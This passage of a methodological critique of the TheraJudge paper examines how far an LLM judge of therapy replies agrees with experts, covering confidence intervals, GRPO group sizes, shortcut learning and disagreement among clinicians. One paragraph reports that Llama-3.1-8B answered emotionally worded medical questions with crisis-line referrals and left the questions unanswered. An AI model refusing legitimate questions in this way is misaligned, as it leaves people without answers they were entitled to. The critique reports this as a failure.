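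Calling the later rise a recovery also assumes that GRPO started from the SFT judge, which the paper leaves unclear. If GRPO started from the zero-shot model, TheraJudge never went through the dip, and the result would show that GRPO avoided a problem with SFT rather than repaired it.

### Which gains are larger than the uncertainty

With only nine systems, the confidence intervals are wide. Over SFT, only the gains in Relevance and Understanding are large enough that the intervals don't overlap:

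| Dimension | SFT interval | TheraJudge interval |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.852 to 0.966 | 0.948 to 0.998 |
| Informativeness | 0.805 to 0.983 | 0.918 to 0.995 |
| Relevance | 0.636 to 0.811 | 0.900 to 0.985 |
| Safety | 0.429 to 0.672 | 0.561 to 0.958 |
| Empathy | 0.459 to 0.978 | 0.709 to 0.979 |
| Helpfulness | 0.820 to 0.980 | 0.694 to 0.986 |
| Understanding | 0.646 to 0.862 | 0.882 to 0.987 |

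A gain can be real even when the intervals overlap. The two judges scored replies from the same systems, so an unusual draw of systems will often raise or lower both ICCs together. A better test would draw one set of systems for both judges, compare their ICCs, and repeat this many times. If TheraJudge's ICC were almost always higher, the gain would be convincing. This test might well confirm the gain on Guidance, where the overlap is small, but it seems less likely to confirm the gain on Helpfulness, where TheraJudge's lower bound is below the SFT judge's.

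TheraJudge's interval overlaps the best closed model's on every dimension where TheraJudge leads. On Relevance, for example, Claude's interval runs from 0.394 to 0.987 and contains TheraJudge's.

The Safety interval may be even wider than its bounds in the table indicate, because they are 0.397 apart but the printed width is 0.901. If the lower bound has a misplaced decimal point and should be about 0.056 rather than 0.561, the printed width is correct to within rounding. The same correction explains the mismatched Safety widths for the two versions of TheraJudge trained with smaller groups, and Rahman and colleagues write that the Safety intervals are more than 0.90 wide. If the interval is that wide, an ICC of 0.879 would be compatible with almost no agreement about which systems are safer, and the largest gain in the study would also be the least certain.

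### Groups of 4, 8 and 16

The team trained TheraJudge three times, sampling 4, 8 or 16 verdicts per input:

| Dimension | SFT | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.929 | 0.980 | 0.948 | 0.989 |
| Informativeness | 0.895 | 0.977 | 0.988 | 0.983 |
| Relevance | 0.760 | 0.953 | 0.927 | 0.960 |
| Safety | 0.605 | 0.896 | 0.835 | 0.879 |
| Empathy | 0.874 | 0.884 | 0.808 | 0.932 |
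| Helpfulness | 0.921 | 0.857 | 0.866 | 0.945 |
| Understanding | 0.803 | 0.920 | 0.930 | 0.960 |
| Average | 0.827 | 0.924 | 0.900 | 0.949 |

As group size increased, the average fell from 0.924 to 0.900 and then rose to 0.949, although Rahman and colleagues call the improvement monotonic. Only Helpfulness and Understanding improved at both steps. Safety was best with groups of 4, and Informativeness with groups of 8.

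The three group sizes were separate training runs, and a run with groups of 16 does not pass through one with groups of 8. This doesn't fit their explanation that the result for groups of 8 is a temporary valley in training, which GRPO may cross on its way to a better solution. Chance differences between runs are a simpler explanation, since GRPO samples its own training verdicts and can turn out differently each time. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show how much of the pattern is due to group size. Until then, there is little basis for their prediction that even larger groups would make the judge more accurate.

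Groups of 4 achieved about four fifths of the average gain over SFT that groups of 16 did, while sampling a quarter as many verdicts. They may be a better choice for a team with limited computing power.

The published TheraJudge is the best of the three runs, and the team appears to have compared them on the same test replies that it used for the main results. Its scores are therefore probably a little optimistic. Averaging the three runs gives an ICC(C,1) of 0.924, which is still well above the SFT judge's 0.827. The gains over SFT on single dimensions become:

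- Safety: +0.265
- Relevance: +0.187
- Understanding: +0.134
- Informativeness: +0.088
- Guidance: +0.043
- Empathy: +0.001
- Helpfulness: −0.032

Safety, Relevance and Understanding improved substantially in all three runs. On Empathy, the run with groups of 16 did better than SFT by about as much as the run with groups of 8 did worse, so the gain nearly disappears. On Helpfulness, the runs with groups of 4 and 8 both did worse than SFT. If group size has little effect, these results are fairly good evidence that GRPO added nothing reliable on Empathy or Helpfulness, but the published gains could still be real if larger groups are better for these dimensions.

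### Errors on single replies

For single replies, Rahman and colleagues report only the root-mean-square error (RMSE) averaged over the seven dimensions, which was 1.17 points for the zero-shot judge, 0.96 for the SFT judge and 0.82 for TheraJudge. This comparison uses about 14,000 scores rather than nine system averages, so the overall improvement is better established than the gain on any one dimension.

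The errors are still large. A baseline judge that always gave the experts' average score for each dimension would have an RMSE of about 0.95, based on the spread of the expert scores that Badawi and colleagues published. The SFT judge's RMSE was no better than this baseline's, despite its average ICC(C,1) of 0.827. TheraJudge's mean squared error was 0.67, about a quarter lower than the baseline's 0.90.

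If TheraJudge's single scores vary as much as the experts' do, its ICC(C,1) for single replies would be about 0.63, which is only moderate agreement.

The closed models' errors are also easier to correct than they appear from the headline comparison. GPT-4o's overall RMSE, calculated from the published errors for each dimension, is about 1.00. Much of that error comes from leniency. Subtracting GPT-4o's average leniency on each dimension would reduce its RMSE to about 0.82, the same as TheraJudge's. The same correction would reduce o4-mini's RMSE from 0.93 to 0.84. A clinic that only wanted better scores for single replies could therefore have matched TheraJudge's RMSE by subtracting a constant from each of GPT-4o's seven dimension scores, using a much smaller set of expert ratings. This would not improve GPT-4o's ICC(C,1), which averaged only 0.739, and it would not help a clinic that needs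 an open model for privacy reasons.

The dimensions may also rank differently on single replies. TheraJudge's ICC on system averages is higher for Empathy than for Safety, but *aipsy-judge* (2026) found the reverse when it compared other judges with a psychologist on up to 173 individual items. The judges' combined scores had an ICC with the psychologist of 0.69 on what the study calls boundary safety and only 0.18 on empathy. Because the judges and rubric were different, these numbers do not carry over to TheraJudge, but they suggest that a developer should check Empathy reply by reply before relying on a high system-level figure.

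### New messages but familiar systems

The test measures how TheraJudge handles new messages, but not how it handles replies from a new system. If the data are the 1,000 conversations, all ten sources of replies appear in both training and testing. The judge would have trained on about 800 scored replies from each source, which may be enough to learn that, for example, replies in the style of Qwen-3-4B usually get low scores.

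Such a shortcut could produce results much like the published ones. If a judge recognized the source of every reply and always gave that source's average expert score, its average for each source would match the experts' almost perfectly. Differences between sources account for about 0.29 of the 0.90 variance in the expert scores, so the judge's RMSE on single replies would be about 0.78, slightly lower than TheraJudge's 0.82.

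There is no direct evidence that TheraJudge works this way. The sources also differ in real quality, such as whether a reply includes concrete next steps, and a good judge should respond to those differences. But a judge that relied on style would misgrade an unusually poor reply from a strong model, and it could fail on a model released after training. Rahman and colleagues could test for this by training the judge without one source's replies and measuring its errors on them. Repeating this for each of the ten sources would show which of the seven dimensions still improve when the judge can't rely on a familiar style.

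## Why some dimensions depend on context and emotion

Rahman and colleagues explain TheraJudge's gains by saying that Relevance, Empathy and Understanding require interpreting context and being sensitive to emotion. The ICCs don't support including Empathy among the largest gains, but the explanation could still be right about context and wrong about emotion. Asking what a rater has to know to score each dimension can help check this.

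### What a rater has to know

Guidance and Informativeness are the reply dimensions, which a rater can score largely from the reply alone. For Guidance, the rater can usually see whether a reply contains specific next steps without knowing what the person wrote. Informativeness depends somewhat on the person's message, because the rubric counts detail only if it bears on their concern.

Relevance and Understanding depend on the fit between message and reply, because a reply can only be on topic or accurate in relation to a message. Much of Safety also depends on fit, because most advice is safe for some people and unsafe for others, although some content is dangerous whoever receives it.

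Empathy and Helpfulness depend on how the reply would feel to its reader. Badawi and colleagues define Empathy by the warmth and validation in the wording, which a rater could partly score from the reply. But a 5 requires the reply to acknowledge the person's feelings fully, so the rater must know what those feelings are. In simplified form:

Guidance ≈ g(r),  Understanding = f(c, r),  Helpfulness = h(c, r, z).

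As before, c is the message and r is the reply. The new term z is everything about the reader that the message leaves out, such as their history or how often they have heard the same advice. Neither the expert nor the judge is given z, so both have to guess it. Clinicians and patients also don't always agree about what is empathetic.

This grouping cuts across Badawi and colleagues' division into cognitive and affective scores, since it puts Relevance and Safety together with Understanding.

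### Three hard cases

Suppose a person writes that their mother has died after they nursed her through years of illness, and that they mostly feel relieved and are ashamed of it. One reply offers condolences and adds that grief takes time. The reply is warm, and a judge that scores only its wording will overrate it on Empathy, perhaps giving it a 5. But it misses both the relief and the shame, and it might even make the shame worse by assuming a sadness the person doesn't feel. A judge that also considers the person's message should give the reply lower scores for both Empathy and Understanding.

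Another reply to the same message might be, "You were exhausted and now it's over. Relief doesn't mean you didn't love her." This reply expresses no sympathy, but it describes the person's situation exactly, so it deserves a 5 for understanding. Empathy is harder to score because the rubric's criteria include warm wording as well as validation. Helpfulness depends on the reader, since one person might find the reply comforting and another might find it curt, and experts could reasonably differ by two points.

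The third case, Safety, involves the person in the MentalAlign-70k exchange quoted earlier who thinks they are fat. Advice to count calories is ordinary for someone whose doctor has recommended losing weight, but it could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The opening of the message doesn't show which person wrote it, so a good judge has to notice what the message leaves open as well as what it contains.

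A cautious response can also be wrong for the question. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added sad, angry, happy or desperate wording to factual questions. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes responded to emotionally worded medical questions with crisis-support resources instead of an answer, and its accuracy on one medical reasoning test fell from 43% to 29%. A referral to a crisis line leaves the medical question unanswered, even though it looks safe and caring when read on its own.

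### Where general judges are too generous

General judges overrate empathy more than any other quality. The table shows how far the average scores of Badawi and colleagues' four general judges exceeded the experts' averages:

| Dimension | Depends mainly on | Judges minus experts | Experts' average | Share of available room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Reply | +0.25 to +0.77 | 3.69 | 37% |
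| Informativeness | Reply | −0.14 to +0.46 | 3.98 | 8% |
| Relevance | Fit | +0.05 to +0.43 | 4.49 | 63% |
| Safety | Fit | +0.12 to +0.25 | 4.72 | 71% |
| Understanding | Fit | +0.03 to +0.40 | 4.48 | 52% |
| Empathy | Reader | +0.58 to +0.82 | 4.00 | 68% |
| Helpfulness | Reader | +0.43 to +0.75 | 3.91 | 53% |

The last column divides the judges' average excess by the distance from the experts' average to 5. Safety inflation is small in points because a judge that gave every reply a 5 would exceed the experts by only 0.28. Relative to the room available, the judges inflated Safety about as much as Empathy. They inflated the two reply dimensions least, although GPT-4o's excess on Guidance (+0.77) was nearly as large as its excess on Empathy (+0.82).

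A judge can also match the experts' average score while misjudging individual replies. Claude was barely lenient on Relevance and Understanding, but its scores for individual replies agreed least with the experts' on those two dimensions.

The sample conversation about negative thoughts shows what inflation does to single replies. The expert gave seven of the ten replies a 3 for Empathy, two a 4 and one a 5. GPT-4o gave nine of them a 5 and the other a 4. Ten replies form 45 pairs, and the next table counts how GPT-4o ordered the pairs to which the expert gave different scores:

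| Dimension | Expert's average | GPT-4o's average | Pairs the expert separated | Same order | Tied | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 3.4 | 4.4 | 37 | 24 | 13 | 0 |
| Informativeness | 4.2 | 4.4 | 28 | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| Empathy | 3.4 | 4.9 | 23 | 3 | 20 | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 4.2 | 4.5 | 32 | 13 | 15 | 4 |

GPT-4o's Guidance scores were a full point too high but mostly matched the expert's ranking of the replies, while its Empathy scores preserved almost none of the expert's ranking on that dimension. Subtracting 1.5 from every Empathy score would correct the average but leave nine replies tied at 3.5, including the one the expert thought excellent.

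Five of the ten replies open with "It sounds like", followed by a general remark about difficult feelings. The expert gave all five a 3 for Empathy, while GPT-4o gave four of them a 5. The expert may have given less credit for a stock phrase. But the published example includes only the opening of each reply, so the difference in scores could also come from the rest of the text. One conversation also isn't enough to establish a pattern.

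*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in newer judges. In the study, 15 counselling experts and four language models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5) scored 18 simulated Japanese-language counselling sessions. The models scored Empathy 0.36 to 0.92 points higher than the experts did, although the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-5.5 and Gemini. They scored overall quality 1.17 to 1.93 points higher.

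The judges' written reasons help explain this. The judges often rewarded respectful wording, an orderly conversation and quick movement toward a plan, even when the counsellor showed little emotional depth. The experts criticized many of the same sessions for shallow reflection of feelings and for being too directive.

That study also shows that a judge can give credit for something that never happened. One dimension measured how well the counsellor softened "sustain talk", the client's arguments for leaving things as they are. The simulated clients were compliant and rarely argued, so there was little to soften. All four judges still scored this skill about 0.9 to 1.5 points higher than the experts did.

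### The argument for comparing verdicts

Rahman and colleagues write that comparing a group of outputs teaches the judge fine-grained distinctions in therapeutic quality, and they connect this with the dimensions that need interpretation. They don't spell out the steps, but a full version of the argument would need something like these premises:

1. Fit and reader dimensions require interpretation, so a judge is often unsure about them and its sampled verdicts differ.
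2. The expert's score reliably identifies which of those verdicts are better.
3. GRPO learns more from these differences than SFT learns from the expert's score alone.

It would follow that GRPO should add most to SFT on the fit and reader dimensions.

The first premise is not always true, because a judge can be consistently wrong about something that is hard to interpret. In Kiuchi and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 scored 12 sessions three times each and gave a 4 for Empathy all 36 times, while individual experts' scores for those sessions had a standard deviation of about 0.95. A judge in training that behaved like this would learn nothing about Empathy from GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model's scores may well vary more than GPT-5.5's, but that needs measuring.

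The second premise fails to the extent that expert scores are noisy. If one expert scores a reply 3 for Empathy and a colleague would have scored it 5, the reward favours the verdict that matches whichever expert happened to score it.

The third premise is plausible but not specific to interpretation, because a graded reward should have an advantage over SFT on any ordered scale, including Guidance. TheraJudge also appears to output scores without written reasons, so GRPO can reinforce a better score but can't specifically reinforce a better reading of the message.

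The results support half of the conclusion. GRPO improved on SFT by 0.16 to 0.27 on the three fit dimensions, 0.06 to 0.09 on the two reply dimensions, and only 0.02 to 0.06 on the two reader dimensions. If comparing verdicts helps with interpretation, it seems to help with relating a reply to a message rather than with judging how the reply feels to the reader.

Shi and colleagues trained a compact model to predict empathy ratings, then trained a version that also learned to rank more empathetic rewrites of a reply above less empathetic ones. Adding the ranking task raised agreement with people's comparisons only from 77.7% to 78.0%. This is limited, indirect evidence about GRPO, because the training compared replies rather than verdicts, but it gives no sign that comparisons are especially useful for empathy.

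### How much the narrow spread explains

Restricted range is a simpler possible explanation for the gains on the fit dimensions. The language models' average scores are closest together on these three dimensions, which lowers the ICC and so left GRPO more room to improve on SFT.

Single replies allow a partial check. The errors and standard deviations that Badawi and colleagues published imply a correlation of 0.57 between the general judges' Guidance scores and the experts', averaged over the four judges. If expert scores on another dimension are less spread out, a judge that is equally good at scoring it should have a lower correlation, approximately

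r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Here r is 0.57, and u is the standard deviation of the experts' scores on the other dimension divided by their standard deviation on Guidance. The formula assumes that the judge's errors are about equally large at every score, which is only roughly true on a five-point scale.

| Dimension | Standard deviation of expert scores | Correlation expected from spread alone | Actual correlation |
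|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 1.07 | (baseline) | 0.57 |
| Informativeness | 1.05 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Relevance | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Safety | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Understanding | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Empathy | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The narrow spread accounts for nearly all of the judges' apparent weakness on Safety. It accounts for a little less than half of their shortfall on Relevance and Understanding, so something else, plausibly difficulty with context, makes those two harder. Helpfulness shows no shortfall, and Empathy only a small one. General judges therefore score emotional qualities too high, but they rank single replies on them almost as well as on Guidance.

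These figures are for general judges, not TheraJudge. They make it more plausible that there was a real problem with context, but they don't show that GRPO solved it.

### How much noisy ratings explain

A judge can't agree with experts more closely than the noise in their ratings allows. Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, divided a therapist's empathy into four parts and scored each from transcripts of real sessions. GPT-4o-mini read each therapist turn with some of the preceding dialogue. Three trained raters scored 50 turns for each part. The table gives ICCs for averaged ratings, which are higher than those for single raters:

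| What the therapist does | People with one another | GPT-4o-mini with people |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration: asks about the client's feelings and experiences | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Interpretation: conveys an understanding of them | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Reflection: restates or builds on what the client said | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Emotional reaction: expresses warmth or concern | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The model agreed with people less on emotional reactions (0.60) than on interpretation (0.75), but the human raters' agreement with one another fell by about the same amount, so the lower score may not reflect a weakness in judging emotion. The model fell clearly short of human agreement only on exploration, which a rater can mostly recognize from the therapist's questions. These differences are only suggestive, because the sample was just 50 turns and the raters were students with some training in psychology rather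 than clinicians.

In that study, Chen and colleagues also had models rate nine emotions in clients' speech. GPT-4o-mini's average ICC with people was 0.61, and it did worst on fear, anxiety and depression, with ICCs of 0.45 to 0.49. Gemini 3.5 Flash, given the same prompts and compared with the same human ratings, averaged 0.74 and reached at least 0.66 on all three. Noise therefore doesn't explain all of GPT-4o-mini's disagreement with people. The ratings contained information about emotion that it missed, and a better general model recovered some of it without any training on expert scores.

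The ratings in the Japanese study were much noisier. The ICC for a single expert was only 0.20 on Empathy. If roughly 20% of the variation in one expert's scores reflects something that other experts would also see, even a perfect judge could reach a correlation of only about

√0.20 ≈ 0.45

with that expert. Averaging n experts raises the reliability to 0.20n / (1 + 0.20(n − 1)), which is 0.69 for nine experts, about the number who scored each session. The limit on the correlation then rises to 0.83.

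These numbers don't apply directly to therapy replies. The Japanese experts scored whole conversations without practising together on a shared standard, and the general judges' correlation of 0.49 with the MentalAlign-70k experts on Empathy is above 0.45. Still, noisy Empathy and Helpfulness scores would explain why GRPO added so little on those dimensions, because it would often reward the wrong verdict.

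### How much a correctable offset explains

Perhaps general judges understand emotion well enough but score too generously. Leniency accounts for 30% to 48% of the four judges' mean squared error on Empathy, compared with 3% to 12% on Safety. Subtracting a constant from their scores would therefore help much more on Empathy than on Safety.

People's own Empathy scores seem to behave similarly. Shi and colleagues found that different people used the scale very differently, but that they tended to agree about which of several replies to the same question was more empathetic. The researchers built a test from this observation. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an empathetic and a non-empathetic reply with similar content and length, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a short neutral one. Three to five people rated each reply, and the median ratings determined the order. Automatic evaluators then had to pick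 the more empathetic reply in each pair:

| Evaluator | Everyday questions | Questions with a correct answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 85% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 85% | 78% |
| Earlier score based on warm wording | 25% | 44% | 31% |

The warmth score's low result shows that warm wording alone, such as stock phrases, was a poor guide to what people found empathetic. The two general models did much better, but they were judging replies written to differ in empathy. Both were less reliable when the difference was subtle, as it often is between two competent therapy replies.

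A constant offset can't explain TheraJudge's gains in ICC(C,1), because that measure ignores constant differences. A single offset also wouldn't correct a judge on every dimension. In Kiuchi and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8's ratings almost exactly matched the experts' on partnership (how collaborative the counsellor was) but were 1.17 points higher on overall quality.

The offset between a judge's scores and the experts' can change direction within a dimension. Gemini scored Partnership 0.59 points below the experts when the counsellor was GPT-4-turbo with a one-line instruction, and 1.22 points above them when the same model followed a structured procedure. Subtracting the same constant from both scores would make one of those errors worse. A constant correction is more defensible for Empathy, where the differences between judges and experts did not vary significantly with the type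 of counsellor.

If people agree on the order of replies but not on the level, as Shi and colleagues found, then an expert's Empathy score for a single reply is less reliable than the expert's ranking of replies. TheraJudge's training apparently never uses which of two replies the expert found more empathetic. A reward term like JudgeLRM's relation reward, applied to two replies to the same message, would use that comparison without requiring new ratings.

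### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most direct test of the argument about context is to hide the person's message. Researchers would train four judges on the same ratings: SFT with the message, SFT without it, GRPO with it and GRPO without it. If L is GRPO's reduction in error compared with SFT on a given dimension, the quantity of interest is

L(with message) − L(without message).

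If GRPO improves the judge's reading of context, this difference should be clearly positive for Relevance and Understanding and near zero for Guidance. If GRPO's lead is just as large without the message, the judge is probably using features of the reply itself, such as the style of a familiar system. Training separate judges is better than deleting the message from an existing judge's input, because the unfamiliar input could itself cause errors. TheraJudge's training was short enough to make four runs practical. Experts could also score a sample of replies with the message hidden, which would show how much each dimension depends on it.

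Hiding the message removes all context at once. For a harder test, clinicians could write pairs of messages that differ in one important fact, such as a history of an eating disorder, and attach the same reply to both. The judge should give the reply a lower Safety score with one message than with the other, but almost the same Guidance score. These pairs would also supply unsafe examples, which are scarce in the existing ratings.

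The rival explanations need different tests:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow spread | Choose test replies so that expert scores are equally spread on every dimension | GRPO's advantage over SFT becomes similar across dimensions |
| Noisy ratings | Have several more experts score the same replies, and compare the judge with their average | Agreement rises most on Empathy and Helpfulness |
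| Correctable offset | Estimate each judge's average excess on training replies and subtract it on test replies | Most of the error on Empathy disappears |

Researchers could check the argument's first premise without collecting new ratings. They would record how much the 16 sampled scores differ on each dimension at the start of training, then check whether the replies with more variation improved more. If nearly all the sampled Empathy scores are 5, the small gain on Empathy would have little to do with how hard emotion is to interpret.

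None of these tests measures the part of Helpfulness that depends on the reader. To measure it, researchers would have to ask the people who wrote the messages how the replies made them feel.

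## When the experts themselves disagree

Training a judge on expert ratings assumes that experts can recognize a good answer, that they agree closely enough to define a single target, and that averaging their scores removes only noise. Agreement matters most for TheraJudge, because one rater probably scored most of its training replies.

The assumption that experts recognize quality is easiest to defend for clear errors. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, for example, experts noticed harms that GPT-4 missed. The assumption is harder to defend for effects that take months to appear, such as whether a reply leads someone to seek treatment. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. An expert's rating of a reply is therefore an informed opinion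 and doesn't measure how the reply affects people.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues also tested whether experts agree. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and ADHD, and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90. Three certified psychiatrists with 4 to 13 years of clinical experience spent 90 minutes practising together with the rubric, then independently scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

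The table gives ICC(A,1), the agreement between single psychiatrists in both order and level, and each psychiatrist's average score:

| Factor | ICC(A,1) | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm (5 = none) | 0.16 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm (5 = none) | 0.19 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
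| Correctness | 0.20 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.27 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight values are below 0.40, which Jafari and colleagues treat as the minimum for fair reliability. The low values for the two harm factors may partly reflect restricted range, since the psychiatrists found little harm in most answers. That explanation fits Empathy less well, because its averages range from 2.94 to 4.19. The Japanese counselling study described earlier also found an ICC of 0.20 for single experts' Empathy scores.

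Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised reliability to between 0.22 and 0.56. If other psychiatrists disagree as much as these three, a developer would need about 12 of them to reach a reliability of 0.75 on Empathy and about 32 to reach it on Boundaries.

The psychiatrists disagreed somewhat more on dangerous topics. On answers about suicidal thoughts, each psychiatrist's score differed from the mean of the three by an average of 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 on answers about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most contested category, although their figure for hallucinations is slightly higher than for suicidal thoughts. But the six answers with the most disagreement were all about suicide or self-harm.

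### Different outlooks or an unclear rubric

The disagreements ran mostly in one direction, whereas careless scoring would produce errors in both. Psychiatrist A scored higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. The gap was widest on Boundaries, which covers how clearly an answer states the model's limits and when it advises professional help. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2.

Interviews after the scoring explain much of this. C gave a high Boundaries score only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional, because a model can't know how isolated a user is or what other help they have. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and thought that a safe but cold answer could drive them away.

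Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are legitimate clinical outlooks and doubt that more calibration or discussion would reconcile them. The interviews are good evidence that the psychiatrists applied deliberate standards, although people explaining their scores afterwards may make them sound more principled than they were.

The evidence that the differences can't be reconciled is weaker. On the Boundaries rubric, a 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A 2 describes an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that recommends a therapist, makes no diagnosis and never mentions being from an AI fits neither description, so the psychiatrists had to decide whether stating the model's role or recommending care mattered more. They would probably have agreed almost perfectly if asked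 two yes-or-no questions instead: whether the answer states that it comes from an AI, and whether it recommends professional help. They would still disagree about how much each matters, but the developer could settle that openly when combining the two.

Much of the disagreement also comes from some psychiatrists being consistently stricter than others. If each psychiatrist had given every answer their own average Boundaries score, scores would have been 0.69 points from the three-person mean. The actual figure was about 0.77. For Empathy, the corresponding figures are 0.44 and 0.55. For Active listening, they are 0.14 and 0.37, so most of the disagreement there was about particular answers. Subtracting each psychiatrist's average before training would remove the consistent differences in strictness. This might help considerably on Empathy, but C's Boundaries scores hardly vary, so a judge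 would still learn very little from them.

Jafari and colleagues also misread C's harm scores, which were the highest. They write that C considered the answers more harmful than the others did, but their rubric gives a 5 for no foreseeable harm, so C apparently found the answers the safest. C seems to have thought that the answers rarely did direct harm but usually lacked warmth and a proper disclaimer.

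Other clinicians have agreed much more closely about suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated the safety of chatbots in 90 simulated conversations, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77. *VERA-MH* (2026) describes the rubric they used and credits the rubric's narrower questions and flowchart-like structure with helping LLM judges reach at least the same level of agreement with experts.

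Broad questions seem to have the opposite effect. In *EMPATH* (2026), two clinicians compared transcripts from two emotional-support systems and gave an overall preference. They chose the same system in 47% of 17 comparisons, about what coin flips would produce. A judge matched one clinician 76% of the time and the other 60%. Both figures are higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other, but that agreement was no better than chance and so very easy to exceed.

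### Why 96% agreement can mean very little

Rahman and colleagues report far better agreement in their own study. Three clinicians scored 267 replies on the seven therapy dimensions, and all three agreed 96% of the time. Agreement was highest on Safety (98.8%) and lowest on Guidance (91.6%).

Rahman and colleagues calculated these percentages after reducing each 1-to-5 score to one of two categories, "inadequate" for 1 or 2 and "adequate" for 3, 4 or 5. A clinician who gave a reply a 3 therefore counted as agreeing completely with one who gave it a 5. By this standard, GPT-4o agreed with the expert on Empathy for all ten replies in the earlier sample conversation, even though it preserved almost none of the expert's ranking.

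The replies were also very good. According to the paper's results section, they were final versions that a group of models had already revised using TheraJudge's scores, and they averaged 4.69 out of 5. Almost every score was bound to fall in the "adequate" category. If each clinician independently marks a share q of the replies as inadequate, purely at random, the chance that all three agree is

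q³ + (1 − q)³ = 1 − 3q(1 − q).

This gives 96% when q is about 1.4%, or roughly four replies in 267. For Safety, marking a single random reply as inadequate would produce the reported agreement. The clinicians surely did better than random, but we can't tell that from the percentages. Kappa would be about zero if they had marked replies at random.

Rahman and colleagues also report 100% "majority agreement", meaning that at least two of the three clinicians chose the same category. This always happens when three people choose between two categories.

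The 96% does rule out some kinds of disagreement. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists would have failed this test badly on Boundaries, where C gave nearly everything a 2 and A gave only 3s, 4s and 5s. But the seven therapy dimensions don't include Boundaries, and the test would not detect most disagreements between a 3 and a 5. ICCs for the clinicians' original scores, on replies of more varied quality, would be much more informative.

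A German medical benchmark shows the same effect of a lopsided base rate. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians mark five models' answers to 200 exam-style questions as correct or incorrect:

| Model that wrote the answers | Answers marked correct | Physicians' agreement | Kappa | Agreement expected by chance (implied) |
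|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.6% | 89.1% | 0.618 | 71% |
| Gemma 3 27B | about 43% | 82.9% | 0.656 | 50% |

The share for Gemma 3 27B comes from the full set of 3,800 questions. The physicians agreed more often about the smaller model, but only because nearly all its answers were wrong. After correction for chance, their agreement was slightly higher for the larger model.

These physicians also had a reference answer, while clinicians scoring a therapy reply don't have one. When Philipp and colleagues asked the physicians how difficult each question was, which had no reference answer, their agreement was only 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

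### Whose judgement counts

Even when clinicians agree, they are not the right people to score every dimension. Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, cite studies in which clinicians missed 70% to 90% of the openings for empathy that patients gave them. They also cite evidence that patients and clinicians often rate the clinicians' empathy differently. They therefore chose annotators without medical training, expecting their reactions to be closer to a patient's.

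The disagreement remained when two trained annotators replaced the clinicians. They read 1,296 patients' questions and judged whether each one called for warmth or concern, and whether it called for showing an understanding of the patient's feelings or situation. Their kappas for the two judgments were 0.52 and 0.40. The annotators were not patients themselves, so their ratings are only a substitute for the reactions of the people who wrote the questions.

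Patients can't replace clinicians everywhere either. Psychiatrist A pointed out that telling someone they are doing fine might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. The person reading that reply could reasonably rate it highly for Helpfulness and would have no way of seeing the risk. It might make sense to train a therapy judge's Safety scores on clinicians' ratings and its Helpfulness scores on ratings from people in situations like that of the person who wrote the message. Averaging the two groups' Empathy scores would hide the difference between them, so that difference would be worth publishing first.

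### What each target loses

Judges are usually trained to match the average of the experts' ratings. This works well when raters share a standard and make independent mistakes, but the average can also represent a judgment that none of them made. For example, Psychiatrist A often gave Boundaries a 4 where Psychiatrist C gave a 2. On the rubric, their average of 3 means a partial disclaimer in a somewhat over-directive answer, which matches neither psychiatrist's judgment.

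A judge can learn the same compromise even if nobody averages the scores. Suppose A scores half the training replies and C the other half, and the judge can't tell who scored which. For a reply that A would score 4 and C would score 2, a reward based on squared error favours a 3, which neither psychiatrist would give. With a reward based on absolute error, scores of 2, 3 and 4 all earn the same reward on average.

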